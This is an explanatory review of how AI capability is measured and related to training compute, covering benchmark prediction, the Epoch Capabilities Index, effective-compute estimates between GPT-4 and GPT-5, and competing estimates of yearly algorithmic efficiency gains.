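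This is better evidence that benchmark scores predict one another than that compute predicts them. The method works even for GPT-4, whose training compute OpenAI hasn't disclosed, because it needs only scores on other tests. Training FLOP predicted benchmark scores well within a model family but poorly across families.

Ruan and colleagues also expressed capability in FLOP, by estimating how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match a given model. This is effective compute with Llama 2 as the reference method, but they calculated it from the given model's test scores, so it isn't an independent test of the link between effective compute and capability.

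### How often prediction works

Later results range from discouraging to quite good, and much of the difference comes from what the researchers held fixed. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier experiment and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were noisy or showed no trend. Small changes in set-up also mattered. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one experiment but improved smoothly in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

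However, they used a strict standard, counting a task as predictable only if its scores formed a nearly straight line against a transformed loss, so a sharp S-curve counted as a failure. In one case they traced a missing trend to a set of models whose losses covered too narrow a range.

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, got much better results under controlled conditions. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters with one recipe and predicted scores directly from compute, without predicting the loss first. Their formula is −ln(score) = A/(training compute)^α, where A and α are constants for each benchmark, and it also produces an S-shaped curve. They fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (school mathematics).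 They argue that the two-step method does worse because errors from both steps add up. Their test makes the method look a little better than it is, because they left out runs that scored close to guessing when fitting the curves and extrapolated by less than one order of magnitude.

A neural network can predict task scores more accurately than a logistic S-curve. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), a network trained to extrapolate from earlier results had an average error of 1.99% across 66 tasks, compared with 3.56% for logistic curves. The network isn't limited to a particular curve shape, which helps on tasks where scores level off early or get worse.

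In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked what score a developer can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and good post-training. Using thousands of models, they fitted an S-curve to the score that only the best 2% exceed at each level of compute. At 10^24 FLOP, the fitted score was 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. On four of six benchmarks, the share of models at or below the previous period's curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH, newer models kept scoring above the curve. Most of these periods were only three months long, so the stability on the other benchmarks is weak evidence about changes over several years.

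Compute also left much of the variation in scores unexplained. On the next period's models, the S-curve's error was only about a fifth lower than that of a flat line that ignored compute. Base models trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less. The upper limit of scores followed compute much more regularly, so compute seems to be a better guide to the score developers can achieve than to the score of any particular model.

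### Building the capability index

Any single benchmark covers too short a stretch to compare GPT-4 with GPT-5. Ho and colleagues, at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, solved this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. They borrowed from educational testing, where statisticians compare students who sat different exams. Their formula is

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has one capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes as capability moves away from that point.

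Ho and colleagues fitted all these numbers together to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, so the method depends on overlap in which benchmarks the models took. If several models took both an old benchmark and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is, which makes it possible to compare a recent model that took only the new benchmark with an old model that took only the old one. For this reason, they dropped models with three or fewer scores.

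The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as with temperature scales. Ho and colleagues fixed them by giving WinoGrande, a benchmark of short language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. The formula gives scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5 on WinoGrande. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 4, the same two models would score 12% and 90%.

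The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so any relation between the index and compute is an empirical result, provided the compute figures weren't estimated from benchmark scores. The index also agrees fairly well with the *time horizon*, which is built differently. It measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. A straight line from the index to the logarithm of the time horizon had an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks.

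Epoch AI publishes an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so one unit in the 2025 paper equals very roughly 25 ECI points. Slopes differ between benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, but about 35 more on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

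### From capability to compute

Ho and colleagues connect the index to compute with a straight line:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm, k is the gain in capability when compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. Substituting this line into the formula for a benchmark score reproduces the S-curve in log compute, so the two descriptions agree.

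Fitting one line to all the models would probably make k too high. Models trained with more compute tend to be newer and to use better methods, so k would include some of the gains from those methods. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k separately within three families from Meta, each with four models that share a recipe. They got 0.18 for the original Llama, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, averaging 0.168.

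With the average, ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln(10) ≈ 0.39 units of capability, and doubling it adds about 0.12. To go the other way, from a difference in capability to a multiple of effective compute, the formula is

multiple = e^(difference in capability / k)

GPT-5 is 2.65 − 1.60 = 1.05 units above GPT-4, and e^(1.05/0.168) ≈ 520, so GPT-5 has about 500 times the effective compute of GPT-4. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so OpenAI would have needed about 10^28 FLOP to match GPT-5 with GPT-4's methods. That is more than twenty times Epoch's estimate for Grok 3, so the conversion extrapolates the line far beyond the runs used to fit it. It also assumes that the line has the same slope for GPT-4's methods as for Meta's. The factor of 500 covers everything that made GPT-5 better, including raw compute, methods, data, post-training and thinking time.

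The result is very sensitive to k because k sits in the exponent:

| k | Models used to estimate it | Gain from ten times the compute | GPT-4 to GPT-5, in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | Llama 3.1 | 0.28 | 6,300× |
| 0.15 | Qwen 2.5 | 0.35 | 1,100× |
| 0.168 | average of the three Llama families | 0.39 | 520× |
| 0.18 | Llama | 0.41 | 340× |
| 0.20 | Llama 2 | 0.46 | 190× |
| 0.22 | all models with compute estimates | 0.51 | 120× |

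Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 appears only in a variant of the analysis that includes *distilled* models, which learn partly from a teacher model. Estimates from the three Llama families alone range from 190 to 6,300 times (2.3 to 3.8 orders of magnitude). This uncertainty also affects the paper's estimate of yearly efficiency gains, which uses the same k.

Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the low value for Llama 3.1, but they found no good reason to exclude it. Without it, the average would be 0.19 and the multiple about 250. Llama 3.1 also includes the largest model in the three families, so it is hard to justify leaving it out of a comparison of frontier models. Its value may be low because each unit of capability takes a larger multiple of compute higher up the scale, in which case a single straight line would not fit the data well, but twelve models are too few to tell.

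*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (y being a chart's vertical axis) raises a related objection by comparing the ECI to IQ. Modelling assumptions fix the size of an IQ point, so the step from 85 to 100 needn't be the same improvement as the step from 115 to 130. Converting to compute avoids part of this problem because a multiple of FLOP has a meaning of its own, but the conversion still requires k to be the same at both ends of the comparison.

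### Is capability one number?

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number captures all of a model's different strengths, but they argue that one number still predicts benchmark scores well. The average R² between predicted and actual scores was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The errors followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

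Other analyses also find one strong common factor but disagree about what other factors exist. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that part of this agreement is unsurprising, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds a second, much weaker factor of borderline significance, which combines strength at longer practical tasks with weakness at vision and perhaps mathematics.

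*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) poses the most direct challenge. It rates every model on four abilities, roughly abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, practical tasks and older question-answering tests, and predicts left-out scores much better than a one-number index. Some of that advantage may come from including human test-takers, who find ARC-AGI easy and graduate-level science questions hard, while many models show the reverse. The data cover only 6% of the possible combinations, and repeated fits produced the same four abilities only after the analysts assumed, among other things, that new releases in a model line tend to improve on older ones.

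A single compute multiple is a reasonable summary of average performance across many tests, but the 500-fold multiple between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may not apply to every skill. Zhang and colleagues found that the score attainable with a fixed amount of compute rose on MATH but stayed nearly level on four other benchmarks. An index made mostly of mathematics tests would probably give a larger multiple, and one made mostly of knowledge tests a smaller one.

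### Tuning to benchmarks

Developers can also train models to do well on particular tests, which would raise the index without a matching gain elsewhere. Ho and colleagues checked for this by fitting the index separately to nine benchmarks that leading laboratories had publicly reported and ten that they hadn't. All were from 2024 or later so that their difficulty would be similar. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, but random splits of the benchmarks produced a gap at least that large 22% of the time on average, so the difference could easily be chance.

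The paper describes 0.12 units as a sixth of a year of progress, although at its rate of 0.55 units a year it is slightly more than a fifth. This is equivalent to a factor of two in effective compute. If tuning had raised GPT-5's capability by 0.12 units and left GPT-4's unchanged, correcting for this would reduce the effective-compute multiple between them from about 500 to about 250. Switching between the Llama families changes the multiple by more than that.

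The test would not detect a laboratory training on exam-like tasks in general, because that would raise scores on both sets of benchmarks and leave no gap between them. Zhang and colleagues checked for one kind of inflation, models having seen the questions of the 2025 AIME mathematics competition in training, and found no clear evidence of it. In a post for Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho guesses that tuning should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

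## Estimating how fast training becomes more efficient

The 500-fold gap in effective compute between GPT-4 and GPT-5 comes from both additional raw compute and improvements in methods and data. To separate the two, researchers need to know how quickly the compute required for a given capability falls. They have made several estimates, nearly all from records of existing models, with central values ranging from about a 3-fold to about a 60-fold reduction per year.

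### Defining the multiplier

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, give a formal definition of the efficiency multiplier, which they call the compute-equivalent gain. They wrote it for improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to use a calculator, but it works for any change of method:

1. Train a model with the old method and an amount of compute C, splitting C optimally between model size and data, and measure its performance.
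2. Train another model with the new method and the same C, and measure its performance.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that the old method would need to match the second model.
4. Divide. The multiplier is C′/C.

On the straight line capability = k × ln(training compute) + b, a better method raises b by some amount Δb. The multiplier is the sideways gap between the old and new lines, which comes from setting the old line at C′ equal to the new line at C:

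k × ln(C′) + b = k × ln(C) + b + Δb, so C′/C = e^(Δb/k)

If k is 0.168, the average for Meta's Llama families, a gain of 0.3 capability units at fixed compute is equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 6.

Step 3 is usually hard because hardly anyone trains old models at new scales. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results and could often give only a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that can use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on some tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the multiplier on those tests was more than 20. Multipliers also vary greatly between tests. Training a model to follow instructions gave a multiplier of more than 3,900 on instruction-following but no gain on many other language tasks. A multiplier should therefore be reported with both the measure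 of capability and the reference method.

Researchers usually express progress as a yearly multiplier or as a *halving time*, the time it takes for the required compute to fall by half. A threefold gain per year corresponds to a halving time of 7.6 months, and a tenfold gain to 3.6 months.

### Holding capability fixed

The simplest way to estimate the rate is to pick a level of performance and track the least compute that anyone has used to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this for AlexNet's accuracy at classifying images. Over their whole period the compute needed fell 44-fold, or by half every 16 months, according to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*. (Their factor of 25 covers only the years to 2018.)

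In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did the same for language models from 2019 to 2023, using loss on standard texts as the measure. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, an early large model from Nvidia, halved every 14.9 months. The halving time was 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 months for Gopher. These are yearly efficiency gains of 1.7, 4.1 and 3.3 times, respectively. The ranges of loss that counted as matching Megatron-LM and GPT-2 overlap, so a small change in the target changed the halving time by a factor of 2.5.

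Epoch's article explains why the choice of target systematically affects the estimate. Early developers could reach an easy target by using somewhat more compute, so better methods seem to have saved little. A hard target might have taken them an astronomical amount, so better methods seem to account for almost all of the progress. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) describes a study of image classifiers by Erdil and Besiroglu in which the halving time varied about tenfold with the target.

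In 2025, Ho and several co-authors used this method again with the capability index from their *Rosetta Stone* paper. They took bands of capability 0.3 units wide, found the first model in each band, and fitted a line through the later models that reached the band with record-low compute. The compute needed fell between 2-fold and 400-fold a year, with a median of 10-fold. They also compared models trained with similar amounts of compute and found that capability rose by a median of 0.4 units a year. At k = 0.168, that rise is equivalent to about an 11-fold fall in compute a year, close to the 10-fold median.

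These lines pass through very few models, sometimes only three, so accidents of timing can distort them badly. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for twelve months, training efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million. Ho and his co-authors therefore used the method only as a check on their main estimate.

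### Fitting a statistical model

A statistical model can use all the data at once, so nobody has to pick a target. For their main estimate, the 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues extended Hoffmann's formula for the loss by letting both of its terms shrink over time. With their fitted values, the formula is

L = A/N^0.068 × e^(−0.004t) + B/D^0.040 × e^(−0.036t)

where t is the number of years since a reference date. A and B differ between the texts on which they measured the loss. They left out the fixed floor E because their data couldn't pin it down, and found that including it changed little.

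In this formula, a year of progress lowers the first term as much as multiplying the number of parameters, N, by e^(0.004/0.068) ≈ 1.06, and the second as much as multiplying the amount of data, D, by e^(0.036/0.040) ≈ 2.46. Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute grows by 1.06 × 2.46 ≈ 2.6 times a year, which means the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on many random resamples of the data and reported a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. The median corresponds to a gain of 2.7 times a year, which people usually round to 3, and the interval to a range from 1.8 to 6.3.

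Ho and colleagues used data from about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023, whose losses were measured on two collections of Wikipedia text and an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They tried around 90 versions of the formula and compared how well each predicted the losses of models left out of the fit. The version they chose had an R² of about 0.91 on those models. Pooling the ten best versions gave a similar halving time of 7.8 months but a much wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

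The fit can't reliably show how much of the progress came from using data more efficiently, though the fitted values suggest nearly all of it did. Neither 0.004 nor 0.036 differs significantly from zero, and a higher estimate of one goes with a lower estimate of the other, so only their combined effect is well determined. The estimate also includes gains from both better data and better use of the same data, because the method can't distinguish them, and it excludes post-training.

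Ho and colleagues were cautious about extending the rate over long periods. From 2014 to 2023 it implies a gain of about 22,000 times, but their data don't show a gain of even 10,000 times. Later work on the data and code left the central estimate at about 3 times a year, but the 95% interval with updated data is 1.5 to 64 times a year.

### Whitfill's objection

The formula assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given date. But some laboratories have better methods than others, and each decides how much compute to use knowing how good its own methods are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that this can make the estimate much too high or much too low.

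Suppose, for example, that capability rises by one point for every tenfold increase in effective compute. A small laboratory trains with 10^24 FLOP and a large one with 10^25. Each year, both use four times as much compute (0.6 orders of magnitude) and become 3.2 times as efficient (0.5 orders of magnitude), so each gains 1.1 points. An analyst who doesn't know that their methods differ will estimate the value of compute from the gap between the two laboratories and attribute the rest of the yearly gain to efficiency.

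| | Equally efficient | Large laboratory 3.2 times more efficient | Small laboratory 3.2 times more efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the laboratories | 1.0 points | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Yearly gain credited to compute | 0.6 points | 0.9 points | 0.3 points |
| Yearly gain left for efficiency | 0.5 points | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Estimated efficiency gain | 3.2× a year | 1.4× a year | 40× a year |

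The last row converts the leftover points into compute by dividing them by the gap, which is the number of points the analyst estimates a tenfold increase in compute adds. The true rate is 3.2 times a year in all three cases. If better laboratories also use more compute, the analyst attributes some of the effect of their skill to compute, and the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high only if laboratories with better methods use less compute.

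Whitfill ran a similar test using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper, but with made-up differences in efficiency between laboratories. When he set the true rate of progress to 45% a year, the regression gave 16.5% if better methods tended to go with more data (a correlation of 0.5), and 93% if they tended to go with less (a correlation of −0.5). He warns against taking these figures too seriously, because they depend on how large he assumed the differences between laboratories were.

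Either direction is plausible. A company that can collect and process the most data probably has good engineers, who also find good methods. But a company with better methods can release the leading model without a huge training run, so it has less reason to pay for one.

Whitfill points to the exponent for data as evidence that the 2024 estimate is too high. Ho and colleagues got 0.04, while the corrected fit to Hoffmann's experiments gives 0.37. Those experiments kept the method fixed, so differences between laboratories can't have affected them. The rate of progress is estimated by dividing by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate about nine times too high. This factor applies to the logarithm of annual growth, so growth of 3 times a year would become 3^(1/9), or about 1.13 times a year. The compute needed for a given result would then halve about every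 six years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

The 2024 paper had already proposed an explanation. About 80% of its models with known training compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and Kaplan's and Hoffmann's curves have similar slopes over much of that range, so it is hard to tell a small exponent from a large one with this data. Kaplan's experiments also used a fixed method, and gave an exponent of 0.095 for data. Kaplan's formula has no term for a minimum loss, which makes it more like the one Ho and colleagues fitted. Measured against 0.095, the rate would be too high by a factor of about 2.4 instead of nine, and an efficiency gain of 3 times a year would become about 1.6 times. Whitfill's objection is sound, but comparing the exponents doesn't show that the error is as large as ninefold.

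Comparisons at a fixed level of capability avoid this problem because they don't require an estimate of compute's effect on capability. For pretraining, they gave rates of 1.7 to 4.1 times a year, higher than we would expect if the true rate were 1.13, although they are based on few models.

### Measuring the slope separately

Another way to avoid the problem is to estimate k from models that share a method, then measure progress over time. The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues set k to the Llama average of 0.168 and calculated b for each model from its capability and training compute. This step doesn't assume that different laboratories are equally efficient. Among models that set a new record for capability, b rose by 0.297 units a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This estimate excludes models known to be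 distilled from larger ones. Including them lowers the factor to about 5.

The uncertainty is large, mostly because of k. The slope from Llama 2 gives an estimate of 4x a year, the original Llama gives 5x, and Llama 3.1 gives 20x. Including the statistical error for each family widens the range to 1x to 50x. A low k raises the estimate in two ways. Compute explains less of each year's improvement, so b rises faster, and each unit of b is equivalent to a larger multiple of compute.

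The estimate also depends on which models Ho and colleagues follow. Models that set capability records sometimes do so just because they are very large. When they instead followed the models with the highest b, the estimate rose to 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

They also tried two ways of estimating k from models by many developers. Fitting capability to compute alone gave k = 0.22 and an efficiency gain of 2.7× a year among record-setting models. Fitting it to compute and release date gave 20× a year, which implies a k of about 0.12. Leaving out the date attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute, while including it brings back Whitfill's problem.

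Estimating k from model families is the most direct reply to Whitfill, but it replaces a doubtful assumption about all laboratories with a measurement on twelve models from one company. This approach also assumes that better methods raise the line without making it steeper, which controlled experiments on methods and data can test. Whitfill recommends running experiments or finding cases where something unrelated to a laboratory's methods changed how much compute it used. In a November 2025 article for Epoch AI, he and Ho argued that experiments are the best way to get better evidence.

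### Catching up and leading

The highest estimates come from measuring how quickly developers reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Aaron Scher made the best-known of these estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), for the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

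Scher combined Epoch's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores (5, 10, 15 and so on), he fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. An average weighted by how much he trusted each line gave a 57-fold fall a year.

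The weighted average of 57 is higher than the median of 16 largely because of one line. For a score of 45, the compute needed apparently fell 30,000-fold a year, based on six models released within seven months. Without that line, the same weights give an average of about 25. In the discussion of Scher's full post, a critic argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B had inflated the results, because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic then withdrew the claim about the two models, but still considered the method too sensitive to outliers.

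Two Alibaba models support a high estimate. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. A tenfold saving in that time equals about 40-fold a year. However, the newer model produces much more text while working out its answers, so some of the compute saved in training is spent when the model is used.

Catching up can be faster than progress at the frontier for several reasons:

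- A follower can train on text written by the leading model. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute.
- The leader has already shown that the capability is possible, and often some of how to achieve it.
- The first model to reach a level may have been unusually wasteful, which gives later ones an easy record to beat.
- Later models are more likely to use extra thinking time, and their developers have had longer to tune them to the benchmarks.

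Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach existing capabilities but, as Ho writes for Epoch AI, doesn't give access to higher ones. Suppose the best model so far used 10^25 FLOP. A developer might copy most of its ability with 3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a thirtieth as much. That doesn't mean that distillation with the full 10^25 FLOP would produce a model as good as one trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, because no model that good exists yet to distill from.

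A catch-up rate is therefore a good guide to how soon smaller companies or hobbyists can reproduce today's models, but using it to calculate a new leading model's effective compute would probably give too high a figure. Scher makes the same distinction, although he adds that better methods could matter a lot at the frontier if extra compute brings little improvement there. After weighing his results against earlier work, he estimated catch-up progress at about 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

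### Combining the estimates

In a 2026 post for Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho reviewed the existing estimates and gave a best guess that training becomes 10 times more efficient each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. His figure covers all training, including post-training, which the earlier estimates capture only partly or not at all. He accepts that Whitfill's objection could be devastating for the 2024 paper, and calls the evidence as a whole "pretty shoddy". He still thinks efficiency is likely to be growing several-fold each year, because different methods give estimates in that range and individual cases support it. For instance, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU. He converts this difference to an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

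The agreement between methods is weaker support than it looks, because many of the estimates use Epoch's own compute figures and Ho co-wrote two of the main papers. But his list also includes a separate statistical estimate of 3 times a year by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* includes two more similar figures. In 2025, Dario Amodei guessed about 4 times a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3 from the falling price of using open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. However, the price-based figure measures how efficiently models run, which can improve even if training doesn't become more efficient.

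For leading models, most central estimates put efficiency gains between 3 and 10 times a year. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of about 240 times and 100,000 times. The ranges in the table are not directly comparable, because some are 95% statistical intervals, some show the spread between capability levels or model families, and those marked "judgement" are one person's 80% interval.

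| Estimate | Period | Method | What it counts | Central value per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2019–2023 | Fixed level of loss | Pretraining | 3.3× | 1.7–4.1× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Statistical model | Pretraining, including better data | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3×, or 1.5–64× with updated data |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Up to 2025 | Statistical model | Mostly pretraining | 3× | 2–40× |
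| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Up to 2025 | Slope from Llama families, most capable models | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Up to 2025 | Slope from Llama families, most efficient models | Mostly pretraining | 9× | 3–40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Up to 2025 | Slope from all models, without dates | Mostly pretraining | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Up to 2025 | Regression on compute and date | Mostly pretraining | 20× | 7–40× |
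| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Up to 2025 | Fixed level of capability | Mostly pretraining | 10× | 2–400× |
| MIRI, 2025 | 2023–2025 | Fixed level of capability | Catching up, including distillation and post-training | 16× (median) or 57× (weighted mean) | 2–30,000× |
| MIRI, 2025 | 2023–2026 | Judgement | Catching up, including distillation and post-training | 20× | 2–200× |
| Ho, 2026 | Recent years | Judgement | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |

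## What the efficiency gains consist of and how far they depend on scale

The efficiency multiplier of a scale-dependent method can rise with raw compute even if nobody invents anything new. A yearly rate describes efficiency growth as a function of time alone, so part of the apparent improvement in methods comes from more compute. To find out how large that part is, researchers have to measure what individual methods and datasets contribute at different scales.

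### Taking a modern model apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain implied by Ho and colleagues (2024). They began with *ablations*, experiments in which researchers replace one component of a model with an older version and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. They used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and a target loss of 5.3.

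| Component | What it does | Gain from the newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | transforms the numbers inside each layer | 1.17× |
| Position encoding | gives the model the order of the tokens | 1.44× |
| Normalisation | keeps the numbers passing between layers in a stable range | 1.87× |
| Optimiser | adjusts the parameters | 1.67× |
| Learning-rate schedule | changes the size of the adjustments during training | under 1.05× |

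These gains are small, and they overlap. Multiplying the individual gains of the four components other than the optimiser gives a predicted combined gain of 3.55. When Gundlach and colleagues replaced all four at once, they measured a gain of only 1.33 by comparing fitted lines, or 2.7 by comparing individual training runs.

Multiplying the separate gains also overestimated the combined gain over the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language models before the Transformer. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. The multiplied gains predicted that a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. This may be because components work best with others of their own generation. Gundlach and colleagues compare an ablation to putting a Model T's engine in a modern car, where it might run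 worse than it did in the Model T.

They then added estimates from other research for three improvements they hadn't tested: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brought the total to a factor of about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

### A gap that widens with compute

The missing factor could come from methods that save more in larger runs. To look for them, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with up to 29 million. They subtracted a fixed floor of 1.9 from each loss and fitted a power law to the rest, where C is training compute in FLOP:

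- LSTM: 39.7/C^0.067
- Transformer with 2017-style components: 74.9/C^0.089
- modern Transformer: 86.2/C^0.093

The exponents for the two Transformers are nearly equal, so the components developed since 2017 save about the same fraction of compute at every scale. The LSTM's exponent is clearly smaller. To match a modern Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute that grows as C^(0.093/0.067) ≈ C^1.39. The multiplier is the ratio of the two amounts, so it grows as C^0.39, or by a factor of about 2.4 for each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

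The Transformer reached a loss of 5.3 with about 10^15 FLOP, and the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match it. To reach a loss of 4.4, the Transformer needs about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, and the LSTM needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating the lines to 2017 training budgets gives a multiplier of 77.

The other scale-dependent change is the switch from Kaplan's way of dividing compute between model size and data to Hoffmann's. Gundlach and colleagues calculated its value by assuming that Hoffmann's formula is correct and working out how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's advice. Their equation gives a multiplier of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and roughly 18 at 10^24. These figures use Hoffmann's published constants, which later work corrected. With the corrected constants, the multiplier at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP falls to a little over 2.

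Gundlach and colleagues took 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023 and multiplied the gains at that scale:

| Change | Multiplier | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's split | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's split to Hoffmann's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and the tested components | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

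The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the total. A gain of 3,360 times from 2012 to 2023 is equivalent to 2.1 times a year. That 3,360 is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 they set out to explain. They think the difference could come from better data, other untested improvements or errors in their exponents.

Much of the commentary on this work quotes an earlier version of the paper with different figures, including a total efficiency gain of about 21,400 times for 2017 to 2025. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses those figures to estimate how much efficiency would have improved if developers had kept every training run at 10^18 FLOP. The gain would have been only 155 times, with efficiency doubling every 13 months instead of about every 7. Nearly all of this gain would have come from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

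Estimates based on release dates can't easily separate efficiency gains that depend on scale from those that don't. The compute used to train notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year, so a gain that depends on compute also rises steadily over time. A statistical model that represents efficiency only with a date term will attribute that gain to new methods.

### How the reference method changes the rate

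When a gain depends on scale, the rate of efficiency growth depends on which older method serves as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of models that all use the same method:

1. Each year, a developer trains a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer with 4.1 times as much compute as the year before. The method never changes.
2. Compared with a *dense* Transformer, one that uses all its parameters for every token, the method has a multiplier of 2 at every scale. The multiplier is the same each year, so efficiency growth is 0%.
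3. Compared with an LSTM, the multiplier rises with compute. Because compute grows 4.1 times a year, the multiplier grows by about 63% a year.

The table follows the series for three years, with an arbitrary starting value of 1,000 for the comparison with the LSTM.

| Year | Training compute | Multiplier against a dense Transformer | Multiplier against an LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 2 | 1,000 |
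| 1 | 4.1× | 2 | 1,630 |
| 2 | 17× | 2 | 2,660 |
| 3 | 69× | 2 | 4,330 |

Both columns are correct. For the same training runs, effective compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year measured against the dense Transformer and 6.7 measured against the LSTM. The second rate is higher because an LSTM would fall further behind each year, even though the developer has found nothing new since year 0. A fast rate measured against an old method can therefore occur without any improvement over current methods.

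The growth rate of exactly zero depends on assuming that mixture-of-experts models save a constant factor of 2. Forethought cites two studies that found larger savings, 7 times at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20 times at 10^20 FLOP in the other. In both, the saving increases with compute. If that is right, the multiplier against a dense Transformer would grow too, though the growth rate would still generally depend on which reference model is used.

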